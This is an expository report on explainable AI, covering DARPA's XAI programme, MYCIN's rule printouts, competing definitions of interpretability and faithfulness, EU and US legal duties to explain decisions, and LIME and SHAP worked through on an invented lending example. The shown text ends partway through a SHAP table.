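# Explainable AI: Whether Explanations Let Users Judge a System's Strengths, Weaknesses and Future Behaviour

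## Why users need explanations of AI systems

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that seeks ways to show people how AI systems arrive at their outputs. In August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA invited proposals for a four-year programme of the same name. In the announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency asked for systems that explain individual decisions, show users their overall strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. It attributed the need partly to AI's success, because the methods that worked best were harder for people to understand than the ones they replaced.

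### How training produces a system that nobody wrote

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function that takes in a description of a case (the input) and returns a result (the output). When a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, the input is one application, and each item the model uses from it, such as the applicant's income or existing debts, is a feature. The output might be a probability of default, or just "approve" or "refuse". In text, the features are words or pieces of words, and in a photograph they are pixels. Here "feature" always means an item of the input, although researchers who study the insides of AI models also use the word for a pattern that a model has learned to detect.

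A model uses parameters to turn its input into an output. These are numbers that fix how much each quantity counts towards the result, and an algorithm sets them during training instead of developers entering them by hand. To train the loan model, developers would collect past applications together with a record of who repaid. They would run the model on these examples, measure how far its outputs fall from the known answers, and let the algorithm adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They would repeat this many times, until the errors stopped shrinking. The developers do not choose the rules that result. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the workings of AI models, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

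A model can learn unreliable patterns from its training examples along with reliable ones. Suppose developers train a model to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It may learn that reviews containing "horrible" tend to be unfavourable, which will remain true. It may also learn that reviews naming a certain admired actor tend to be favourable, which holds in the training examples but fails when the actor makes a bad film. The algorithm keeps both patterns because they reduce the error during training.

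In a very small model, a person could find the bad rule by looking at the parameters. If the loan model only multiplied each feature by one parameter and added up the products, a large negative parameter on existing debts would mean that debts count heavily against an applicant. But most leading systems are neural networks, which have many layers of arithmetic between input and output. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, computes a weighted combination of numbers from the previous layer and passes the result on. These weights make up most of a network's parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image model might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects.

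A weight deep inside such a network links one unnamed quantity to another, so a reader can learn nothing from its value alone. Labelling the neurons does not solve this because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. There are also billions of weights. OpenAI's announcement *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the outcome of training as a dense web of connections "that no human can easily decipher". Some researchers have tried to train more readable networks by holding most of the weights at zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that people could follow the resulting computations unusually well. However, the networks were less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters,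 a small fraction of what a leading model contains. Many users could not inspect the weights anyway, because companies often give access to a model without releasing them.

How hard a model is to predict depends partly on the kind of output it produces. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, as the loan model does when it returns "approve" or "refuse". A person guessing its output has only a few possibilities to choose from.

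A language model produces text. Developers first train it to continue passages from an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to give useful answers. It can produce almost any text, and it may answer the same question differently when asked again.

An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next. DARPA had in mind vehicles trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a reward for good outcomes. Many of today's agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser and a memory, so they can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

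### Programs that could print their reasoning

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were different because people wrote their rules. A well-documented example is MYCIN, which a Stanford University group built to advise physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a retrospective account by its builders, describes two main parts. A knowledge base held what specialists knew about infections, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then conclude C". An inference engine applied these rules to a patient, generally by working backwards. To find out whether C was true, it looked for rules that conclude C and then tried to establish A and B. It prompted the physician for facts that no rule could supply.

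MYCIN could record and print its steps because each one used a rule that a person had written. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which the physician, when asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then prints the rule it is working on, Rule 037. The program has already established the organism's reaction to a standard stain, its rod shape, and its ability to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next rule in the chain, which uses the family to identify the organism. The command HOW shows the grounds for a conclusion. For the finding about oxygen,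 MYCIN cites Rule 027. For the stain, it prints that the physician supplied the answer at question 11.

This facility grew out of a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter by the MYCIN group, recounts how Edward Shortliffe, one of the builders, added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code. The group then saw that an English version would be useful to physicians as well. When the group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey showed what physicians wanted, but not whether the printed rules made them better judges of the advice. The chapter also expresses a hope, common in later work on explainable AI, that people who understand how a system reaches its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely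 to trust it on new ones, though that trust might not be justified.

The great merit of the printouts was that they showed the actual rules that had produced the conclusion. Their limits became clear when William Clancey built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. Under one of those rules, certain bacteria are likely causes of meningitis in patients treated with steroids. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) explains that MYCIN could print this rule and show its place in the chain, but could not give the medical reason for the link, because nobody had entered one. Nor could it justify considering one hypothesis before another, an order that often depended on how the rules were numbered. So even a complete and accurate trace left learners with questions, although every rule in the system was open to inspection.

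Expert systems declined for other reasons. DARPA described the early ones as too expensive to build and too brittle for the complexities of the real world. Machine learning worked better, but it did away with the list of rules that a program could print.

### Who asks for an explanation

People want explanations of AI systems for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Developers want to know why a system fails so they can fix it. They can inspect the parameters, change the training data and try again, so an incomplete, technical clue may be enough. A person affected by a decision, such as an applicant turned down by a bank, wants to know whether there are grounds to contest it or what would have to change for a different result. This person may never see the system and may deal with it only once.

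A user here is someone who relies on a system's outputs or actions but did not build it. Users cannot repair the system, and each time they use it they have to decide whether to go along with it. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) similarly says that users want help deciding whether and how to act on an output, and sometimes help justifying what they did. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) suggests two questions a user might ask a system: "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if ...?". Developers might ask both too, but the second matters especially to users because they can do little about a system's faults beyond anticipating its behaviour.

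The boundaries between these groups are loose. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles not their own. A physician may rely on a diagnostic system in the morning and help investigate its mistakes in the afternoon. The distinction still matters because researchers have not served all the groups equally. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) points out that researchers often developed explanation methods without a particular setting in mind, or mainly to help developers and other researchers inspect models, so the methods' value to users can be unclear. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the rigorous documentation regulators and auditors ask for may conflict with the simplicity users want.

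DARPA's programme focused on users, and its announcement gives two examples of them. The first is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches large collections of data. The analyst must decide which items deserve more resources and which to report as evidence. The analyst must also weed out the algorithm's frequent false alarms and notice when it drifts, meaning that the model gradually becomes a worse fit for the data it processes.

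The second example is a test operator who tries out a new autonomous vehicle or other system and has to decide how and when to use it on future missions. This is harder than the analyst's task, because the analyst can check a recommendation against other evidence before acting, while the operator has to judge behaviour that has not happened yet. DARPA noted that field conditions often depart from the design specifications and that people will want to use these systems on missions nobody planned for.

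### Mental models and the trouble with averages

Anyone who works with a system for a while forms some idea of how it behaves, with or without an explanation. Researchers call this idea a mental model. Even a crude mental model can be useful. An analyst who does not know what a neural network is may still notice that the algorithm raises the alarm over fishing boats whenever there is fog, and so know which alarms to check first. A mental model can also be wrong, for instance if the analyst has seen three such alarms in fog by coincidence. For a user's purposes, a mental model is good if it lets the user correctly predict what the system will do.

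DARPA planned to measure users' understanding of AI systems directly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a presentation to prospective applicants by the programme's manager, lists what an evaluator might test under the heading of mental models, including whether users understand individual decisions, can assess the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do. Users' ratings of how clear and useful they find an explanation appear under a separate heading, satisfaction. This separation was sensible because a person can be pleased with an explanation and still predict the system badly.

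Users need more than a reliable figure for how often a system is right, because accuracy can differ greatly between kinds of input. In an invented example, developers test the analyst's algorithm on 1,000 items of video and find that it classifies 950 correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent. It gets 891 of the 900 daytime items right, but only 59 of the 100 night items. The analyst can therefore expect an error rate of 1 per cent on daytime items and 41 per cent on night items. The overall accuracy also depends on the mix of footage. If half of next month's footage comes from the night, accuracy will fall to 79 per cent without any change in the model. The analyst needs to know which inputs the algorithm gets right and which it gets wrong. Researchers call the line between them the error boundary.

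Real systems show the same unevenness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of leading general-purpose systems "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a difficult task and fail at one that looks simpler. This is awkward for users, who expect a system that can do the harder task to manage the easier one. The same report finds that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Part of the reason, as Barez and colleagues argue, is that two models can give identical answers on a test while computing them differently. If one uses features that stay informative and the other uses a shortcut, like the actor's name in the film reviews, their scores will match only until the inputs change.

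An average success rate leaves out even more when the system is an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes several properties that a success rate combines, including whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions and how severe the consequences are when it fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. This matters a great deal to DARPA's operator, because two vehicles that each complete 95 of 100 missions may differ greatly in how severe their failures are.

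Better statistics can fill some of these gaps. Developers could publish separate scores for day and night footage, which might well help the analyst more than an explanation of any single alarm. But someone must first think to separate those conditions and have test cases for each. An operator who sends a vehicle into conditions its designers never considered has no score to consult, and must rely on whatever they learned about the system from earlier missions.

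## Competing definitions of explainable AI

Researchers had no agreed definition of explainable AI when DARPA launched its programme, and they still disagreed years later. DARPA chose a demanding definition, reported by Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, that requires a system to explain its rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and its future behaviour. Other definitions drop or replace some of these requirements, so a system may be explainable under one definition but not another.

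### What DARPA asked for

The rationale clause concerns one output at a time. It corresponds to two of the questions that DARPA, in its presentation to applicants, wanted users to be able to answer: "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" If the intelligence analyst's algorithm flags a fishing boat, a rationale would explain what in the footage led to the flag and why the algorithm did not class the boat as ordinary traffic.

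The clause about strengths and weaknesses concerns whole classes of input. It corresponds to the questions "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?", and a good answer might be that the algorithm is reliable in clear weather but raises false alarms in fog. The analyst could have a correct rationale for every alarm so far and still not know this, because an explanation of why the algorithm flagged one boat need not include how often such alarms are false.

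None of the questions on DARPA's list is directly about what the system will do next. The closest is "When can I trust you?" The clause about future behaviour is still useful, because a user can know that a system fails in some condition without knowing how it fails. For example, an operator may know that a vehicle is unreliable on ice but not whether it will stop, slow down or turn back.

The remaining question, "How do I correct an error?", was optional. In its announcement, DARPA ranked the capabilities roughly by difficulty. Explaining individual decisions was the most basic, and explaining the overall model's strengths and weaknesses was more advanced. Letting users find and correct mistakes was the most sophisticated, and DARPA thought correction would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

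Gunning and Aha explain that DARPA preferred "explainable" to words such as "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of its interest in the psychology of explanation. They concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but insist that explanations must be judged by how they help people, which requires experiments with people. On this approach, explainability depends on the user as well as the system. The same explanations might prepare an experienced test pilot for a vehicle's next mission but not help a new recruit.

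### Interpretability as several different properties

Much of the research uses "interpretability" instead of "explainability", often without defining it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that the word covers several distinct ideas. Some concern transparency, or how a model works, and others concern post-hoc explanation, or what else people can learn from a trained model.

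Lipton further divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Later researchers often use "simulatability" to mean how well a person can predict a system's outputs by any means, as do later sections of this report. Decomposability means that each feature, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. A loan model that adds up 5,000 clearly labelled features might be decomposable, although working through it by hand would take hours. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the products, one can prove that training will reach a single solution. Lipton notes that there is no such guarantee for deep neural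 networks.

Even a clearly labelled parameter can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model estimates people's risk of flu. Its parameter for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, the parameter may be positive because vulnerable people are more likely to be vaccinated, and a reader who saw only that parameter might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

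Post-hoc explanations leave the model unchanged, so developers can keep one that is accurate but opaque. These explanations include written justifications, images that highlight the pixels to which an output was most sensitive, and similar past cases, such as other tumours that resemble the one in question. As Lipton points out, people explain themselves in much the same way, and the process by which they make a decision may differ from the process by which they later explain it. Developers may, however, optimise the explanations to satisfy people, deliberately or not, and end up with ones that are plausible but misleading.

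Lipton therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in what sense. Linear models and decision trees are not always more interpretable than neural networks, because a very large linear model or a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact network. Lipton also observes that a person deciding whether to trust a model may care about which examples it gets right, as well as how many. If a model makes mistakes on inputs that people would have judged correctly, human supervision is worth keeping. Knowing which examples a model gets right is close to DARPA's clause about strengths and weaknesses, but transparency does not guarantee that knowledge. A person who can work through every calculation by hand knows what the model will output, but not whether that output is correct.

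### Faithfulness to the system

Researchers disagree more deeply about what makes an explanation good. Some judge it by whether it matches what happened inside the system, some by whether its audience understands it, and others by what the audience can do with it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. For instance, some developers train a second model on human-written explanations and use it to write an explanation for each of the first model's outputs. The text tends to be plausible because it imitates human explanations, but it may not match the first model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg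 imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. In Rudin's account, what people usually call an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. A surrogate must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, 10 per cent of the explanations are wrong, and users cannot tell which ones.

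An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misstate the reasons for them. Rudin describes a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, a surrogate model used to explain it could reproduce most of its predictions using race. A judge who relied on the surrogate would wrongly believe that the model predicts arrest because a person is black. The judge might then expect a high score for an older black defendant with no record, when the model would give a low one.

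If a model is simple enough, users can read the model itself. Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest from more than 130 factors, with a model made of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which is about as accurate. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh it separately, and Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this. Judges using the three-rule model could see what it leaves out by reading the rules.

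DARPA had assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability, and its announcement included a chart of the trade-off. Rudin calls the chart fictional because it has no data behind it and no units on its axes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. But reading the models helped the team correct problems in the data and expose false assumptions, which led to significant improvements.

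Rudin's case is most persuasive where the features already mean something to people, such as age or income. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that many developers consider neural networks significantly more accurate at tasks such as image recognition and translation. The case is harder still to make for language models, because the more readable networks researchers have trained so far are far less capable. Jacovi and Goldberg add that claims of readability also need checking. For example, many language models use attention, a mechanism that gives each word of the input a weight. Researchers treated attention as readable in itself until later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

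Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that an explanation simpler than the model must lose information. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. This position seems more workable for systems that cannot be replaced with a few simple rules, but it depends on being able to measure faithfulness. People cannot measure it by judging an explanation's quality, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

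Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check is worthless unless it could refute the explanation. In one example from earlier work, researchers randomise the model's weights, and if a method still produces the same explanation, it explains nothing about the model. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different checks rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Conclusions can therefore vary between tasks and models, and validation remains an open problem.

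### Understanding by the audience

Other definitions start from the person who receives the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a machine learning system interpretable when someone can explain or present it in terms a person understands. They distinguish the need to know general patterns, for example to look for bias, from the need to know the reasons for one decision, such as why a particular loan was refused.

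Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on more than 250 publications, largely from the social sciences, to establish what people expect of an explanation. One finding is that people's questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that classifies pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Someone who asks why the label was not "octopus" needs a different answer, which is that the system only classifies arthropods.

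People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. A loan applicant who hears that most similar borrowers defaulted will still want to know why those borrowers defaulted. Explanation is also social, in that the explainer considers what the listener already seems to believe, and the listener can ask further questions. Miller therefore counts three things as explanation: the process of working out the causes, the resulting account, and the process of conveying it to someone.

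An explanation that selects only some causes can still be faithful, provided those causes really operated. But Miller concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, so his account is a better guide to the part of DARPA's definition about rationale than to the rest. A system could answer every question of the form "why this and not that?" without showing the user where it tends to fail.

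Philosophers would call Miller's view pragmatic. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, which treat an explanation as the correct answer to a question whether or not anyone can follow it, from pragmatic theories, which treat it as a good answer for a particular audience. The paper favours the pragmatic theory for AI because users' understanding matters so much there, but acknowledges that the standard must then be kept from becoming merely subjective.

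The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to accommodate both truth and audience. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should follow these principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle sets no standard of quality.
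- Meaningful: the intended audience understands the explanation.
- Explanation Accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output. A system can be wrong about a case and still explain accurately how it reached its answer.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

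"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict, since a detailed explanation may be accurate but too difficult for its audience. It gives the example of a neuroscientist who describes a new finding differently to a colleague than to untrained friends. The principles therefore allow different levels of detail.

NIST's Knowledge Limits principle resembles DARPA's clause about strengths and weaknesses, but it makes the system responsible for recognising when it might fail, whereas DARPA wanted the user to know. In NIST's example, a classifier of bird species should decline to answer when the photograph shows an apple or is too blurred. The difference matters when a system is confident and wrong, because it will give no warning and only a user who already knows its weaknesses will hesitate.

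### What the audience can do with an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability through understanding, but they want researchers to establish it by testing what people can do. In the most demanding tests, experts use explanations to carry out a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Less demanding tests give lay people a simplified task, which may be to predict the system's output. The least demanding tests involve no people and rely on a proxy, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most suitable once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats understanding itself as a set of abilities.

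DARPA's definition largely belongs with these, since two of its three clauses concern what a user will know about future cases. A weakness of this approach is that an explanation can improve people's performance without containing anything true about the system's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg show how with an invented system that highlights certain words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. The system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the correct outputs and fewer of the incorrect ones. Yet the highlighted items have nothing to do with the computation. A warning light would have helped users just as much without misleading them about the reasons. The highlighting might be good enough for a user who only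 has to decide when to overrule the system, but it would not satisfy DARPA's rationale clause.

### Whether explanation is the right goal

Some philosophers think these disputes rest on too strict an idea of explanation. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the field should aim at understanding instead. In science an explanation traditionally has to be true, and Páez holds that nobody can meet this condition for the individual decisions of an opaque model. Scientists regularly gain understanding from models that are literally false, so understanding does not have to meet the same condition. It also depends on who is trying to understand, and nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to acquire a computer scientist's expertise.

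Fleisher builds on the same idea, defining a system as explainable when it comes with an explanation that puts its stakeholders in a position to understand why it made its decision. Fleisher uses this definition to answer the charge that surrogates merely rationalise. Scientists learn from idealised models that deliberately misrepresent what they describe, such as a model of real gases in which molecules take up no space. A surrogate might likewise give real understanding even though it computes differently from the original and sometimes gives a different output. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) also answers Rudin by distinguishing idealisation from deceptive explanation.

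The comparison with physics is only partly valid. Physicists know when they can safely ignore the size of molecules, but a judge who receives a surrogate's rule usually does not know for which defendants it is wrong. A surrogate may also cite the wrong cause, such as race when the model used age, and this error is not a simplification.

A more radical doubt is whether anyone needs explanations at all. Fleisher reports that the lack of agreement about terms has led some critics to question the usefulness of the research. Another argument is practical. People seldom want an explanation for its own sake; they want systems that are accurate, safe and fair, and perhaps they can secure these things directly. *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote's paper on medical AI, treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it may make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or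 to help clinicians and machines reach good decisions together. One of the alternatives to explainable AI that Grote examines is reliabilism, roughly the view that a good record of performance can justify relying on a model that nobody can explain.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept part of this. They say aircraft collision-avoidance systems, for example, need no explanations because people have studied the problem well enough and validated the systems in real use. They think explanations become necessary when the problem is incompletely specified. For a complex task, nobody can list every situation in which the system may fail, and nobody has yet turned ideas such as fairness into a full set of requirements. DARPA's test operator faces an incompletely specified problem before every unfamiliar mission.

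### Four test cases

Each of the following cases gives the user something of value, or seems to, but lacks something that at least one definition requires:

- Printout: developers give the user every parameter of a large neural network.
- False story: a bank's system tells a loan officer that it refused an applicant because of low income. The officer finds this convincing, but the model actually relied on the applicant's postcode.
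- Failure list: developers give the user a reliable list of conditions in which the system fails, with no reasons.
- Experienced user: after years of working with a system, someone can predict its outputs but cannot say why it produces them.

Applied to these cases, the definitions give the following results.

| Definition | Printout | False story | Failure list | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
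| Rudin | No, too large to read | No | No, only a summary of outputs | No |
| Lipton, simulatability | No, too long to work through | No | No | No, predicts without following the calculations |
| Miller | No, nobody has selected the relevant causes | No, wrong cause | No, gives no cause | No |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | No | Understandable, but may fail a prediction test | Partly, as a general pattern | Passes a prediction test without an explanation |
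| Phillips and colleagues, NIST | Accurate but not meaningful | Meaningful but not accurate | Arguably, as information about the system | No |
| Fleisher | No | No | No, gives no reasons | No |
| DARPA | No | No, not the real rationale | Meets the clause about weaknesses | Can predict, but has no rationale |

The printout is perfectly faithful because it is the model, but it is too long to work through. At one multiplication per second, a person would need almost 32 years to do a billion of them, which is not a reasonable time on any reading of Lipton's definition. Páez argues that even someone who examined all the weights and the training data would not understand the network's specific decisions. A printout of Rudin's three-rule model, by contrast, would be an excellent explanation, though it would not show the user how often the rules are wrong or which people they are wrong about.

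NIST's separate principles are most useful in the case of the false story. Phillips and colleagues state that an explanation can satisfy both Explanation and Meaningful without correctly reflecting the system's process, so they add Explanation Accuracy. Miller's account excludes the false story because it requires an explanation to cite causes, although a false story can be as contrastive, selective and well adapted to its listener as a true one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) suggests treating plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. Because people explain things to teach, assign blame or persuade, the paper treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

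The loan officer could discover that the explanation is false by using it to predict other decisions. If low income was the reason, an otherwise identical application with a high income should succeed. If the model rejects that one too, the officer has grounds to doubt the explanation. One such test might not be conclusive, since the model could have used both features, but without it the officer would not have thought to look elsewhere.

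The definitions diverge most over the failure list. Rudin would rather call such things summaries or trends than explanations, and under Miller's account the list doesn't answer any question about why something happened. Yet it directly answers one of DARPA's questions, and the intelligence analyst might well find it more useful than a faithful account of a single alarm. But the list gives the analyst no basis for predicting failures that aren't on it. If it includes fog but not smoke, the analyst has to guess whether the algorithm will fail in smoke. An analyst who knew that the algorithm depends on sharp outlines could reasonably predict that it would.

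The experienced user has an ability that most explanations aim to produce. If understanding consists of abilities, as Speith and colleagues propose, this user seems to have at least some of it. Páez maintains that explainable AI aims to provide more than a functional understanding of a system. Whatever understanding the user has, the system did nothing to convey it. The user cannot put the skill into words, so a new colleague will need years to acquire it.

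### What the law asks

Legal duties to explain also concern either one decision or a whole system. US credit rules concern one decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific, principal reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders generally comply by listing up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high relative to credit limits.

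In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions such a right only in a non-binding recital. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula, a detailed description of every step or an inaccurate account of the assessment would not meet this standard. It might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would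 have changed if the personal data had been different.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that employers use in hiring and banks use to assess credit. When an organisation uses one of these systems in making a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already does.

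Articles 13 and 14 concern the whole system and come closer to what DARPA wanted for users. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover its capabilities, limitations and accuracy, which in effect calls for something like the failure list. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

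The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Whether those two articles bind a provider in December 2026 therefore depends on the amended timetable. People can already rely on the Court's ruling when they ask about a decision that falls under the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

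## Explaining a single decision

The EU's Court of Justice suggested explaining a single decision by telling customers how different data would have changed the result. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining single decisions, and LIME, SHAP, Anchors and counterfactual explanations are among the most widely used. In all four, a program changes the input to a trained model and observes the effect on the output. None of them relies on the model's own account of itself, which is what people get when they ask a language model why it gave an answer.

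The four are easier to compare using a small invented example. A lender approves anyone who has both a steady job and sufficient income, and anyone with large savings. Each of the three conditions holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others, so the eight possible combinations are equally common. The lender approves five of them: the four with large savings, and the one with a steady job and sufficient income but without large savings. The average approval rate is therefore 5/8.

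Applicant A has the job and the income but not the savings, and the lender approves. A real user would see only the approval, but the reader here also knows the rule and can check each explanation against it.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME produces a surrogate that only has to imitate the model near that input.

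LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image. It runs the model on each copy and records the output. It then weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width chosen by the person running LIME. Close copies get a weight near 1 and distant ones a weight near 0. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted results and presents the fitted parameters as the explanation. It limits the number of features in the linear model to keep the explanation short.

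The lender has only eight possible kinds of applicant, so LIME could use all of them instead of a random sample. If it weights all eight equally, the fitted model gives +1/4 to A's job, +1/4 to A's income and −3/4 to A's lack of savings. The last figure is large because the lender approves every applicant with savings and only a quarter of those without. If LIME counts only A and the three applicants who differ from A in a single condition, the values become +1, +1 and 0, because taking away the job or the income turns approval into refusal, while adding savings changes nothing.

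Intermediate widths give intermediate values. If each further difference from A halves an applicant's weight, job and income get +0.44 each and the lack of savings gets −0.56. If each further difference quarters it, the values are +0.64, +0.64 and −0.36. So which feature looks most important depends on σ, even for the same lender and applicant.

A user can conclude from a LIME explanation roughly how the output rises and falls as the features change near this input, if the linear model fits well there. The fit may be poor. With equal weights, for example, the fitted model gives A a score of 1/2, although the lender's actual output is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the original model is highly irregular even close to the input. They suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and showing the user that estimate.

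Even an approximate explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94 per cent of test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. There is no reason to expect that pattern to hold outside this dataset.

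### SHAP: dividing up the difference from the average

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. It does this using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

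For A, the gap is 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. Imagine someone who learns A's features one at a time and works out the chance of approval after each. At first it is 5/8. Learning about the job raises it to 3/4, and learning about the income raises it to 1, where it stays when the lack of savings comes to light. If the lack of savings comes first, however, the chance drops to 1/4. The job then raises it to 1/2 and the income to 1. A feature's contribution depends on the order, so its Shapley value is the average over all the possible orders:

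| Order of learning | Job | Income | No savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, income, savings | +1/8 | +1/4 | 0 |
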